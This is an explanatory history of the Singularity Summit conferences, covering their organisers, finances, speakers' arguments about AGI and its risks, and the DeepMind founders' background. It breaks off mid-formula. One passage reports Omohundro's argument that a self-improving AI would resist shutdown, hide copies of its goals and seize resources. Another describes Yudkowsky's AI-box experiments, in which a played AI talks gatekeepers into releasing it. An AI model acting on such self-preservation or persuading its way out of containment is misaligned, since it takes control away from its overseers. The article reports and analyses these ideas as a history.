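# The Singularity Summit, 2006–2012: who met there and what it did for the founding of AI labs

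## What was the Singularity Summit, and who ran it?

The Singularity Summit was a public conference on artificial intelligence and the long-run future of technology. The Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, ran it seven times between 2006 and 2012, at first in the San Francisco Bay Area and later alternating between New York and the Bay Area. AI researchers, neuroscientists, philosophers, investors and science-fiction writers spoke there. Many of them did not share the institute's main worry that people would build machines far smarter than themselves and that those machines might destroy humanity.

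Most of the later interest in the Summit comes from an encounter in August 2010, when two founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google later bought, used the event to reach Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder turned venture capitalist. Thiel became their first major investor. To judge how much the conference contributed to that investment, or to later AI companies, it helps to know what sort of event it was, who paid for it and what its organisers wanted.

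### The ideas behind the name

The word "Singularity" had two meanings at the time, which are easy to confuse. The first was about the pace of change. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a notice published by Fight Aging! in spring 2006, describes the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had made the word popular, used it in roughly this sense. By the time of the 2009 Summit, he was predicting that machines would pass human intelligence by 2029, according to Forbes (2009).

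The other meaning, usually called the intelligence explosion, is about a threshold. The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity will also design better machines than people can. Those machines will design better ones still, and so on. runamock quoted Good's passage to readers of the technology site Slashdot in 2007, in *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit*. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) makes the same argument in more modern terms. Machines overtake people in one domain after another, eventually including the design of AI, and from then on each improvement in AI helps produce the next.

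Predicting rapid technological change is different from predicting an intelligence explosion. Rapid change could come from a dozen technologies over several decades, with no person or system in charge. An intelligence explosion might start with a single system, whose goals would then matter enormously. The institute cared mostly about the intelligence explosion, while the conference covered both.

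The AI of the 2000s was narrow, with each program built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. It matters to this argument because those tasks include AI research. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Good called this an "ultra-intelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

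Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, uses the term "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence whose designers have given it goals that are good for people. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he described it as "goal architectures for benevolence". The danger he had in mind doesn't require an AI to hate people. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) describes an AI that displaces humanity as a side effect of using up things people need to live, such as oxygen or physical space. The newsletter calls this an "existential risk", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a threat to the survival of the species.

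### From hastening superintelligence to fearing it

Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was seventeen. He then wrote design documents for a superhuman AI, and on New Year's Day 2000 he published "The Plan to Singularity". On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, internet entrepreneurs who funded it. These dates and most of those below come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a footnoted chronology.

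The institute at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Its tax forms gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in July 2001 it launched a programming language, Flare, to help build one. It cancelled Flare in 2003. Between those dates, Yudkowsky had come to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, which made hurrying to build one look like a very bad idea. Between 2002 and 2005 he staged what he called AI-box experiments, in which he played an AI locked in a computer and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. He played against three gatekeepers, and all three let the AI out.

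The Singularity Institute shifted its emphasis towards existential risk gradually, although its December 2012 newsletter claimed that it had argued since its founding that self-improving AI is an existential risk. The claim is partly true, since its first mission statement used the word "Friendly". But the institute was then writing its own programming language for building AI, and warning people was not its main work. In its tax forms, the mission for 2007 put the word "safe" in front of artificial general intelligence and added the aim of fostering a research community. The institute did not undertake to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" until 2010.

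The institute was also tiny. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that it needed an executive director and some "extremely bright programmers". Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and in February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area.

The Singularity Institute's patron was Thiel. By the usual account, Yudkowsky met him in 2005 at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, Thiel matched other people's gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000, and the fundraiser reached the full amount. He joined its board of advisors on 13 February 2006, according to Timelines, and the first Summit opened exactly three months later. He remained an important funder until 2015.

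### Seven Summits

Accounts differ on who founded the conference. A 2012 press release from Singularity University, the company that eventually bought it, names Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders, although its first paragraph credits the institute. Kurzweil was a co-founder of Singularity University and its chancellor at the time, which may have influenced that account. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute's own archive page, lists Kurzweil, Thiel and the institute as founders. The most reliable source is probably the oldest, a notice Fight Aging! published before the event, which called the institute "the principal driving force". Thiel helped pay for the conference, and Kurzweil brought a famous name and a recent book.

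The first Summit was a one-day event at Stanford University. The San Francisco Chronicle previewed it as a gathering to ask what becomes of "mere mortals" once machines can outsmart their makers. Yudkowsky told the paper that the arrival of such machines could go extremely well or extremely badly, depending on whether people "get it right". The Chronicle also called the event a "coming-out party" for transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human biological limits. The programme was less partisan than that suggests. Bostrom spoke on existential risk, but the speakers also included the environmental writer Bill McKibben, whose talk was titled "Being good enough", and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who was trying, as he put it, "to muse rationally".

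The table lists every summit, with dates from Timelines. The notes on admission draw on *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax forms, posted on the discussion site LessWrong. The last column shows the income the institute reported from its programmes, excluding gifts. These figures come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, where the extracted data begin in 2010.

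| Year | Dates | Place | Admission and attendance | Programme revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May | Stanford University | free | none |
| 2007 | 8–9 September | Palace of Fine Arts Theatre, San Francisco | reportedly free; about 600 people | – |
| 2008 | 25 October | San Jose, California | first with a registration fee | – |
| 2009 | 3–4 October | New York | paid; larger than 2008 | – |
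| 2010 | 14–15 August | San Francisco | paid; reputedly the largest so far | $158,891 |
| 2011 | 15–16 October | New York | paid | $282,134 |
| 2012 | 13–14 October | Nob Hill Masonic Center, San Francisco | paid | $295,086 |

Offshoot conferences also took place in Melbourne, Australia, in 2010, 2011 and 2012.

The attendance figures are not fully reliable. Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, told Chronicle readers to expect more than 700 scientists and technology leaders at the 2007 summit. Reporting from the hall a few days later, Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the crowd at "600 or so". The institute's own later figures are higher. MIRI's archive page gives "over 800" as a regular figure, and the strategic plan of August 2011 gives about 1,000. The institute was trying to attract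 sponsors, so it had reason to round up. Even at the highest figure, the event was small enough for a determined attendee to find a particular person over a weekend.

By then the press took the Summit fairly seriously. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, which opens at a reception for the 2010 Summit, called it "the world's leading forum for serious discussion of incredible things". The talks covered a wide range of subjects. The 2010 speakers included DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the magician and debunker James Randi on scientific consensus, and Irene Pepperberg on nonhuman intelligence. Another talk that year was about a strain of mouse that regenerates tissue. The 2012 programme included Steven Pinker on the history of violence and Linda Avey on personal genomics.

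Kurzweil spoke at all seven Summits. Thiel is on the programme for 2006, 2007, 2009 and 2011, but not for 2010, so he did not share a panel with the DeepMind founders that year.

Speaking at the Summit did not imply agreement with its hosts either. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff to see whether donors should support it. According to the notes (Karnofsky 2011), he told them that many impressive people were "loosely connected" with the institute, for instance as Summit speakers, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff answered by naming Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The exchange suggests that speaking at the Summit does not by itself show that the Summit influenced someone.

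### Who organised it, and what it earned

Three people led the institute during the Summit years. Emerson, the executive director who started the conference, ran the institute during the first three Summits and left in early 2009. Michael Vassar announced that February that he was president, and he led the institute through the Summits of 2009, 2010 and 2011. Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November, a month after the New York event, so he led the institute for only the 2012 Summit.

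Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, organised the Summit from 2010 to 2012. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) names Vassar and Willey as the two people chiefly responsible for what the Summit became. Willey joined as an intern in September 2009 and uncovered an embezzlement within about two months. The institute reported $118,803 stolen that year, more than the entire 2007 Summit had cost. It made her chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer the following April, four months before the Summit that DeepMind's founders attended.

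The Summit was at first a modest expense for the institute and later a modest source of income. The 2007 event cost $101,577, or about $170 a head if Bailey's attendance estimate is right. According to *SIAI*, the institute charged no registration fees and took no sponsorship until 2008. The same analysis dates the first programme income to 2007 and attributes all such income to the Summit, which is hard to reconcile with a free event, so one of those statements is probably slightly wrong. Revenue then rose along with costs, and the Summit made its first surplus in 2010.

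The institute's staff described the Summit to Karnofsky as "(slightly) revenue-positive", and six months later the strategic plan described it as "beginning to yield a profit". Tax filings show that programme revenue, before expenses, nearly doubled between 2010 and 2012 and made up 29.8% of the institute's total revenue in 2011. The 2011 and 2012 figures are best read as upper limits on the Summit's revenue, because the institute also ran rationality workshops in those years and may have charged for some of them. But most of the money must have come from the Summit, because ProPublica lists programme revenue of only $1,203 for 2013, when the institute no longer ran either the conference or the workshops.

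Gifts brought in much more money than the Summit. The staff told Karnofsky that the institute spent around $500,000 a year and had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous twelve months, including $250,000 from Thiel. These were rough numbers, and the 2010 filing shows a higher total of $914,898. Thiel's contribution alone was more than the gross takings of the 2010 Summit.

Although the Summit barely made money, the strategic plan says it "spreads our core message, raises funds, and sometimes brings new top-level researchers". *SIAI* makes much the same case from a donor's point of view. It argues that once the event covered its costs, any supporters or researchers it attracted were effectively free, and that attendees probably gained at least as much from meeting each other as from the talks. Finding AI companies to invest in was not part of the plan. The staff were wary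 of spreading know-how that might help anyone build AGI before the safety problem was solved, and told Karnofsky that doing so could work directly against their mission.

### Why it ended

In August 2011, the Singularity Institute listed the Summit among its top priorities for 2011–2012. It wanted corporate sponsors and more events abroad, provided that those events covered their costs. Late that year, Singularity University asked to acquire the conference. The company ran courses on new technologies for business leaders and students from a campus at NASA's research park in Mountain View. After about a year of talks, it announced the purchase on 6 December 2012, less than two months after the last Summit.

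Under the terms that Singularity University published, it took over the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org web address, while the institute promised to change its name and to stay on as co-producer in some later years. On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

The announcements didn't include a price, but the institute's tax filings contain a weak hint. After two years with nothing under sales of assets, the institute reported $332,324 for 2012 and $365,806 for 2013. The summaries of the filings don't show what it sold, and the line is a net figure that can cover other things (in 2014 it was negative). If most of the money came from the Summit deal, the buyer paid something approaching $700,000, well above the institute's net assets of $430,443 at the end of 2011.

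Muehlhauser said the institute sold the Summit because the conference had done its job. He wrote in the December 2012 newsletter that the institute had spent twelve years largely on building a movement and could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. In November 2012, Yudkowsky and three others had worked on a single problem at a week-long mathematics workshop, an early example of the research that would follow. The pivot became official policy a year after the buyer's offer, which suggests that the offer at least contributed to Muehlhauser's reasoning. But the Summit had never fit closely with the institute's work. Joshua Fox, a research associate of the institute, welcomed the sale because he thought the conference was "always off-topic" for it and much closer to what Singularity University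 did.

The new owner planned an expanded Summit built around its own courses, from energy systems to design, and according to Timelines it did not continue the original tradition. EA Global took on some of the old Summit's character. It is a conference series of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Amy Willey organised EA Global in some years.

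## What did speakers say about building AGI and about its dangers?

The largest group of speakers at the Summits came from outside AI research. They were neuroscientists, biologists, economists, writers and executives, and few of them talked about machines that might destroy humanity. Other speakers hoped to build AGI within a decade, and a few thought the forecasts were nonsense.

### Who was on stage

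The table sorts everyone named in MIRI's archive of Summit talks. Each person counts once per year, under what they were best known for. Yudkowsky and the institute's successive heads count as risk advocates regardless of what they spoke about, and sceptics are only those who came mainly to dispute the forecasts. The last column counts talks mainly about the dangers of advanced AI or ways to make it safe, judging by their titles and any surviving transcripts and reports. It excludes panels, interviews and introductions. Some of these judgements are debatable, and another reader might move a name or two in any row.

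| Year | Speakers | AI researchers | Futurists | Risk advocates | Investors | Sceptics | Others | Talks on AI's dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 14 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 of 11 |
| 2007 | 20 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 of 19 |
| 2008 | 17 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 of 13 |
| 2009 | 27 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 14 | 3 of 26 |
| 2010 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 of 20 |
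| 2011 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 1 of 23 |
| 2012 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 of 15 |

By this count, only 14 of 127 talks were mainly about AI's dangers, and six of those were in 2007. Across the other years, about one talk in thirteen was. The 2008 programme had none, and Yudkowsky didn't speak that year.

Futurists made up about a third of the speakers at the first two Summits and a seventh at later ones, while the share from other fields rose from about one in eight to half. Carl Zimmer, a science writer who attended in 2009 as a sceptic, wrote in Scientific American that the speakers included both Singularity advocates and scientists working on everything "from robot cars to gene therapy". A weekend ticket that year cost $498, according to Myers (2009) in *Machine Intelligence*, and a broad programme was presumably easier to sell at that price.

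The sceptics' column understates how much doubt the audience heard, because Rodney Brooks of MIT and Peter Norvig of Google, who questioned the forecasts in 2007, count as AI researchers. The Singularity Institute (2009) also announced Philip Tetlock, who studies how well experts predict political events, though the archive has no talk by him. The investors' column may be one short for 2006, because Upcoming's event notice, *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, lists the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson as a speaker.

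### Kurzweil's forecast and the people building AGI

Kurzweil observed that the computing power a given sum of money buys had doubled at regular intervals for decades, and he expected the doubling to continue. Because the brain does a finite amount of computing, he argued, a cheap computer would eventually match it. Bailey reported that Kurzweil, speaking by video link at the 2007 Summit, predicted that a $1,000 laptop would do so within fifteen years. Hardware doesn't think by itself, so researchers would also have to find out how the brain works and copy its methods. Kurzweil expected this to give human-level AI before 2030. People would then add the new intelligence to their own minds. In this scenario, machines never take over from humanity, because people have by then turned themselves into the superintelligent machines.

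Norvig questioned the trend from the same stage. He pointed out that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year for a century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil answered that his claim was about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. An Apple II computer cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a far better iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. This is a good defence of exponential growth in computing, but it gives less support to the rest of the forecast, which needs a separate argument that faster computers would transform human life.

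Copying the brain was the most criticized step. In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers, who hadn't attended, attacked Kurzweil for supposedly claiming that scientists could work out the brain's design from the genome. Kurzweil replied that he had not claimed this. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes him as saying that the evidence would come from many kinds of study, including work on single neurons and scans of the connections between them.

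He acknowledged that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could go badly wrong, and said the outcome would be clear by 2045, according to The Independent's report on the 2010 Summit. But he thought the same technologies were the remedy. In a 2009 talk answering his critics, which The New Atlantis (2009) covered live, he told the audience that it was these exponentially growing technologies "that will save us".

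These ideas predated the Summit. Kurzweil's book had come out in 2005, and when he presented it at the Council on Foreign Relations two months later, the host said it was already in its fourth printing (*An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*). In July 2006, two months after the first Summit, he told a meeting of senior AI researchers that a machine would pass for human in conversation within 25 years, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*.

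The people trying to build AGI were mostly more interested in how to teach a machine than in trend lines. Sam Adams of IBM thought the only way to build AGI was to have it learn through a childhood, as people do. His Joshua Blue project aimed at the abilities of a three-year-old. Such a system picks up patterns from experience before it understands them, which Adams called "superstition", and then has to forget the false ones aggressively. Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI company called Novamente, wanted to release AI babies and pets into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users would enjoy teaching them. In the title of his 2007 talk, he promised a good Singularity in nine years "if we really, really try". Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., thought AGI would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years, and quite likely in less than five.

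Barney Pell, who ran the search company Powerset, said most AI researchers avoided AGI because it was very hard and funding was difficult to get. He said better AI would at some point become central to better products, whose revenue would pay for more work on AGI, and the cycle would repeat, according to *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007). This cycle has a gap at the start, when somebody has to pay for research before there is any product to sell.

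### Bostrom on existential risk, 2006

Nick Bostrom spoke third at the first Summit, after Kurzweil and Hofstadter. His talk was titled "Artificial Intelligence and existential risks", but only a few sentences of it were about AI.

He began by sorting risks by how many people they affect, how badly, and how probable they are. A car theft affects one person, who recovers. At the other extreme are what he called existential risks, which affect all future generations and allow no recovery. These include extinction and anything else that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, such as a repressive regime that lasted forever, even if nobody died.

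Bostrom next argued that most of the danger comes from human activity. People have survived earthquakes, meteors and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be surprising if one of these wiped them out in the next hundred, but new technologies have no such record. He cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave a figure of 50% for the next century, and the philosopher John Leslie, who gave 30% for the next five. His own figure was 25%. He conceded that all these numbers were "grabbed from a hat", and that people who think the risk is large are the most likely to write books about it. But he argued that even a risk of 1% or 2% would deserve a great deal of attention, because the whole future is at stake.

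Bostrom included a badly programmed superintelligence in a long list of possible disasters, along with nuclear war, pandemics and somebody switching off the computer simulation we live in, if we live in one. He put superintelligence near the top of the things that might ever cause a sudden extinction.

Bostrom thought that people neglect existential risks partly because they are insensitive to scale. He described an experiment in which people offered $80 on average to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He told the philanthropists in the audience to keep this in mind, because even a tiny reduction in existential risk was arguably worth more than anything else they could do, at least for a utilitarian. He suggested Friendly AI research, among other projects, but warned that an idea that looks good can turn out to increase the risk (*Bostrom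 talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, 2007).

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) made the argument four years before the Summit. The Summit brought it to an audience that included possible donors, and Thiel was among those who opened the day. The institute also came to adopt Bostrom's framing. Its 2010 mission, to improve humanity's odds of surviving new technology, could have come from this talk.

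### Yudkowsky and Omohundro on self-improving machines, 2007

In one of his two 2007 talks, Yudkowsky separated three ideas that people were calling the Singularity. Two were Kurzweil's accelerating change and Good's intelligence explosion. The third, which he called the "event horizon", was the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's claim that nobody can predict a future shaped by minds much smarter than ours. Yudkowsky argued that someone could accept any one of the three without the others. The classification seems to have started at the Summit, and David Chalmers cited it three years later in a philosophy journal.

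The classification also shows where Yudkowsky differed from Kurzweil. An intelligence explosion doesn't depend on hardware getting faster on schedule. In answer to a question, Yudkowsky said that a billion operations a second might be enough to start one, but that writing the program would take another hundred years' worth of science.

Yudkowsky's other talk was about Friendly AI. In one of his examples, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and give it their values, and it vetoes a civilisation that abolishes slavery and gives women rights. So even a machine that faithfully follows its makers' values could do great harm by preserving their mistakes. Yudkowsky had already written a book-length treatment of Friendly AI for the institute, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

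Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems and sat on the institute's advisory board, gave the most original talk about danger. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he argues that a machine that keeps rewriting itself will become more predictable, because self-improvement pushes every design towards the same kind of behaviour.

Economics textbooks call that behaviour rational choice. A rational agent has a utility function *U*, which scores possible futures by how much the agent wants them, and beliefs about how likely each future is. It picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, the sum over all futures *s* of P(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*). A chess program's utility function might be the number of games it wins.

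Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would end up like this even if its programmers built it quite differently, because departures from rationality waste resources. He imagined someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Animals have such flaws because evolution removes only those that matter in situations they actually encounter. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to find and remove such flaws in advance. An agent with none of these flaws must behave as if it were maximising expected utility, according to a theorem that Omohundro adapted from earlier economists.

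He then considered what such an agent would want. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and usable energy, so almost any goal leads to four subgoals, which Omohundro called drives:

- **Efficiency:** the system does more with the resources it has.
- **Self-preservation:** a system that someone has switched off can't pursue its goal. A chess program would resist shutdown even if its programmer had never thought of the possibility. It would also guard its utility function, perhaps by hiding copies.
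- **Acquisition:** the system gathers more resources. Since most resources are in space, the chess machine "wants to build a spaceship".
- **Creativity:** the system looks for new ways to reach its goal. Omohundro hoped that this drive might produce things people value, such as music.

A designer can give a system goals that override a drive, but this puts the system at a disadvantage, so it remains under pressure to follow the drive. Omohundro feared that the first three drives together would produce something like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". He concluded that the choice of utility function was critical, and that people still had time to choose well.

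The argument's weak point is the convergence step. The theorem applies only to a system that can find its own flaws and fix them without breaking anything else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who were sympathetic to the idea, called the arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical" in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, and tried to supply the missing mathematics.

Omohundro's Summit talk was an early presentation of the four drives, and perhaps the first public one, but he told his audience that he had already written a paper with the full argument and a mathematical appendix. He posted it on 5 October 2007 as *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, noting that he had presented the analysis at the Summit. The well-known version is *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted that November and published in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first AGI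 conference. Its abstract drops creativity, adds a drive towards self-improvement and doesn't mention the Summit. He presented it in Memphis that March (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). By 2014 it was prominent enough for Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) to examine it alongside four much older landmarks in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

Voss spoke immediately after Omohundro, according to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, and the two then shared a panel. Omohundro had said that a chess program might try to preserve itself. Voss asked the audience to imagine the equivalent of 100,000 PhD scientists working around the clock on ageing. He also expected AI to end poverty in developing countries and to give everyone a wise moral adviser. Thiel had opened the weekend by saying that the 21st century would be far greater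 or far more terrible than the 20th, or both.

Several speakers accepted that there was a danger and proposed remedies. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, rejected fixed rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because a machine with access to its own code could rewrite them. He wanted AIs to have something like a conscience and public source code that outsiders could inspect. James Hughes, who ran a think tank on emerging technologies, thought self-willed machine minds were very likely within fifty years (Hughes, 2007, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*). He suggested that governments might control them as they control nuclear weapons. Bailey, who reported all this for Reason magazine, thought neither governments nor lone builders could be trusted with such machines, and concluded that people should hope the institute built a friendly AI first.

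### Chalmers on the intelligence explosion, 2009

Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the 2009 Summit in New York. He wrote the talk up as a long paper, *The Singularity* (2010), which analyzes Good's reasoning to identify the premises a critic would have to reject.

He defines three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

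1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence is coming. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is far more cautious than most Singularity forecasts. Each premise also applies only if nothing, such as a nuclear war or a deliberate ban, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

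Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, such as a learning algorithm, a better version should soon exceed human intelligence. Simulating a brain isn't such a method, because a more accurate copy wouldn't be more intelligent than the original. Chalmers still expects such simulations to help people find a method they could improve.

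The third premise, which comes from Good, tacitly assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers the case where it doesn't. If a 10% improvement in one generation allows only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the improvements never stop, but they add up to only about 21% and there is no explosion. Chalmers thinks the assumption is plausible over a limited range, which is all the argument needs.

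He also shows that the argument does not need the disputed notion of general intelligence. It can rest on programming ability instead, if better programmers can build systems that program better still. It is then an open question whether the abilities people care about would improve along with programming ability, and he finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

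Chalmers's forecast was more cautious than Kurzweil's. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the bottleneck was software, so extrapolating from hardware was of little use. Kurzweil replied from the stage on the first day in New York, disputing Chalmers's advice on how to pursue the Singularity and dismissing some of his questions as not very important. The New Atlantis's reporter wasn't impressed by the reply.

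Chalmers was interested in these ideas as a student and came across the term "singularity" in 1997, but he writes in a footnote to the paper that the invitation to the 2009 Summit "spurred" him to think further. He also thanks people at the event, and Vassar by name, for discussion and comments. By 2009 the idea of an intelligence explosion was 44 years old and had attracted little academic work, which Chalmers's paper changed to some extent. He later answered 26 commentaries in a follow-up article, also called *The Singularity*, and the Australian National University's entry for the original paper lists 427 citations. He might eventually have written the paper without the invitation, but of all the talks examined here, his is the clearest case of the Summit causing work that lasted.

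### The doubters

Some doubters didn't believe the Singularity was coming. One was Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, who spoke in 2011. He wrote in *In the Year 9595* that the Singularity is ten years away "and always will be". The doubters at the first two Summits accepted more of the case for it.

Douglas Hofstadter spoke after Kurzweil in 2006 and used cartoons of his own to mock the prediction that people would upload their minds to computers, Jurvetson recalled in *short attention span theater* (2006). He doubted the short timescales and the promises of immortality. But he was also bothered that mainstream scientists were ignoring the core ideas without offering serious arguments against them, according to *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blog post about his talk. One attendee wrote in *Is the singularity near?* (2006) that Hofstadter's best point was that the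 subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The attendee found Kurzweil's ideas interesting but couldn't yet see much science in them.

Hofstadter took the danger seriously. In a 2008 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said that Kurzweil's future "certainly would spell the end of human life". Before the first Summit, he had organised academic symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and had published a paper on the subject.

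Brooks's opening talk in 2007 was titled "The Singularity: A Period, Not An Event". He began by saying that the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons in 1783 couldn't have asked sensible questions about aircraft noise, because too much of the world that makes it a problem didn't exist yet. He accused Hollywood of the same mistake in reverse, since its films add a single superintelligent robot to the present world. By the time AGI arrives, he argued, people will have lived with household robots and brain implants for years and will have changed themselves, so there may be no clear "us" and "them". In *The Panasonic Professor*, goatchurch (2007), a science-fiction blogger who transcribed parts of the talk, noted that Brooks drew attention to having said "when" and not "if".

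*Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007) reports that Brooks thought an accidental superintelligence about as likely as accidentally building a 747 in the back yard, and that he raised the possibility that people aren't clever enough to build AGI at all. His picture of gradual change challenges Yudkowsky's, in which a single system might pull ahead of everyone, but he mostly described how such change might go and gave little reason why a machine that can redesign itself couldn't outpace the society around it. The danger he took most seriously was a nearer one, robots with the authority to choose their own targets, and he wanted governments to write rules into the Geneva Conventions before any robot had that authority.

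John Horgan, a science journalist, debated Kurzweil in 2008. He objected to the brain-copying step because nobody knows the "neural code", the rules by which the firing of brain cells becomes perception, memory and thought. Horgan argued that each mind may be irreducibly individual, which would make it extremely hard to extract one from a brain and run it on a machine. IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* reports that he concluded the Singularity was a religious vision, "a kind of rapture for nerds". He too had published his case before the debate, in a piece on consciousness for a June 2008 special report on the Singularity by IEEE, the engineers' association.

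The debate doesn't seem to have changed either man's mind. Horgan later called the event "a revival meeting for the faithful" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. In *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), a member of the same audience predicted that a long-term business plan that ignored the Singularity would soon look incompetent. Horgan's objection counts against uploading and any other forecast that relies on copying the brain, but much less against AGI that needn't work as a brain does, such as one built with a learning algorithm.

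## Where did the plan for DeepMind come from before the 2010 Summit?

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg came to San Francisco in August 2010 with a research plan and a company name, and they had a particular investor in mind. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, the opening slide of Hassabis's talk carried the DeepMind logo, three months before the company was officially founded on 15 November. For ten years, Legg had known people who took AGI seriously, some of them connected with the Singularity Institute. Hassabis had spent most of that time making video games and studying memory.

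### Shane Legg and the measure of intelligence

Legg, a New Zealander trained in mathematics, started out as a software engineer, mostly at American AI companies, including Intelligenesis, later called Webmind, which Ben Goertzel ran before Novamente. Yudkowsky gave a talk there in 2000, around the time the Singularity Institute was founded and six years before the first Summit. Legg credits the talk with making him take superintelligence seriously.

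Legg also helped name the field. Goertzel needed a label for a book about general-purpose thinking machines, and the two came up with "artificial general intelligence". According to Frontier Voices, a site of machine-written profiles, they didn't know that a researcher named Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security.

In 2003 Legg went back to university to write a doctorate under Marcus Hutter in Lugano, Switzerland. Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the university's notice of Legg's thesis defence, describes AIXI as a theory of prediction joined to a theory of decision. To predict, the agent uses every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward.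 AIXI is much like the rational agent in Omohundro's 2007 talk, with a definite rule for forming its beliefs. No real computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider.

Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, used the same ingredients to define intelligence as a single number. In words, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, an agent's score is

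Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*)

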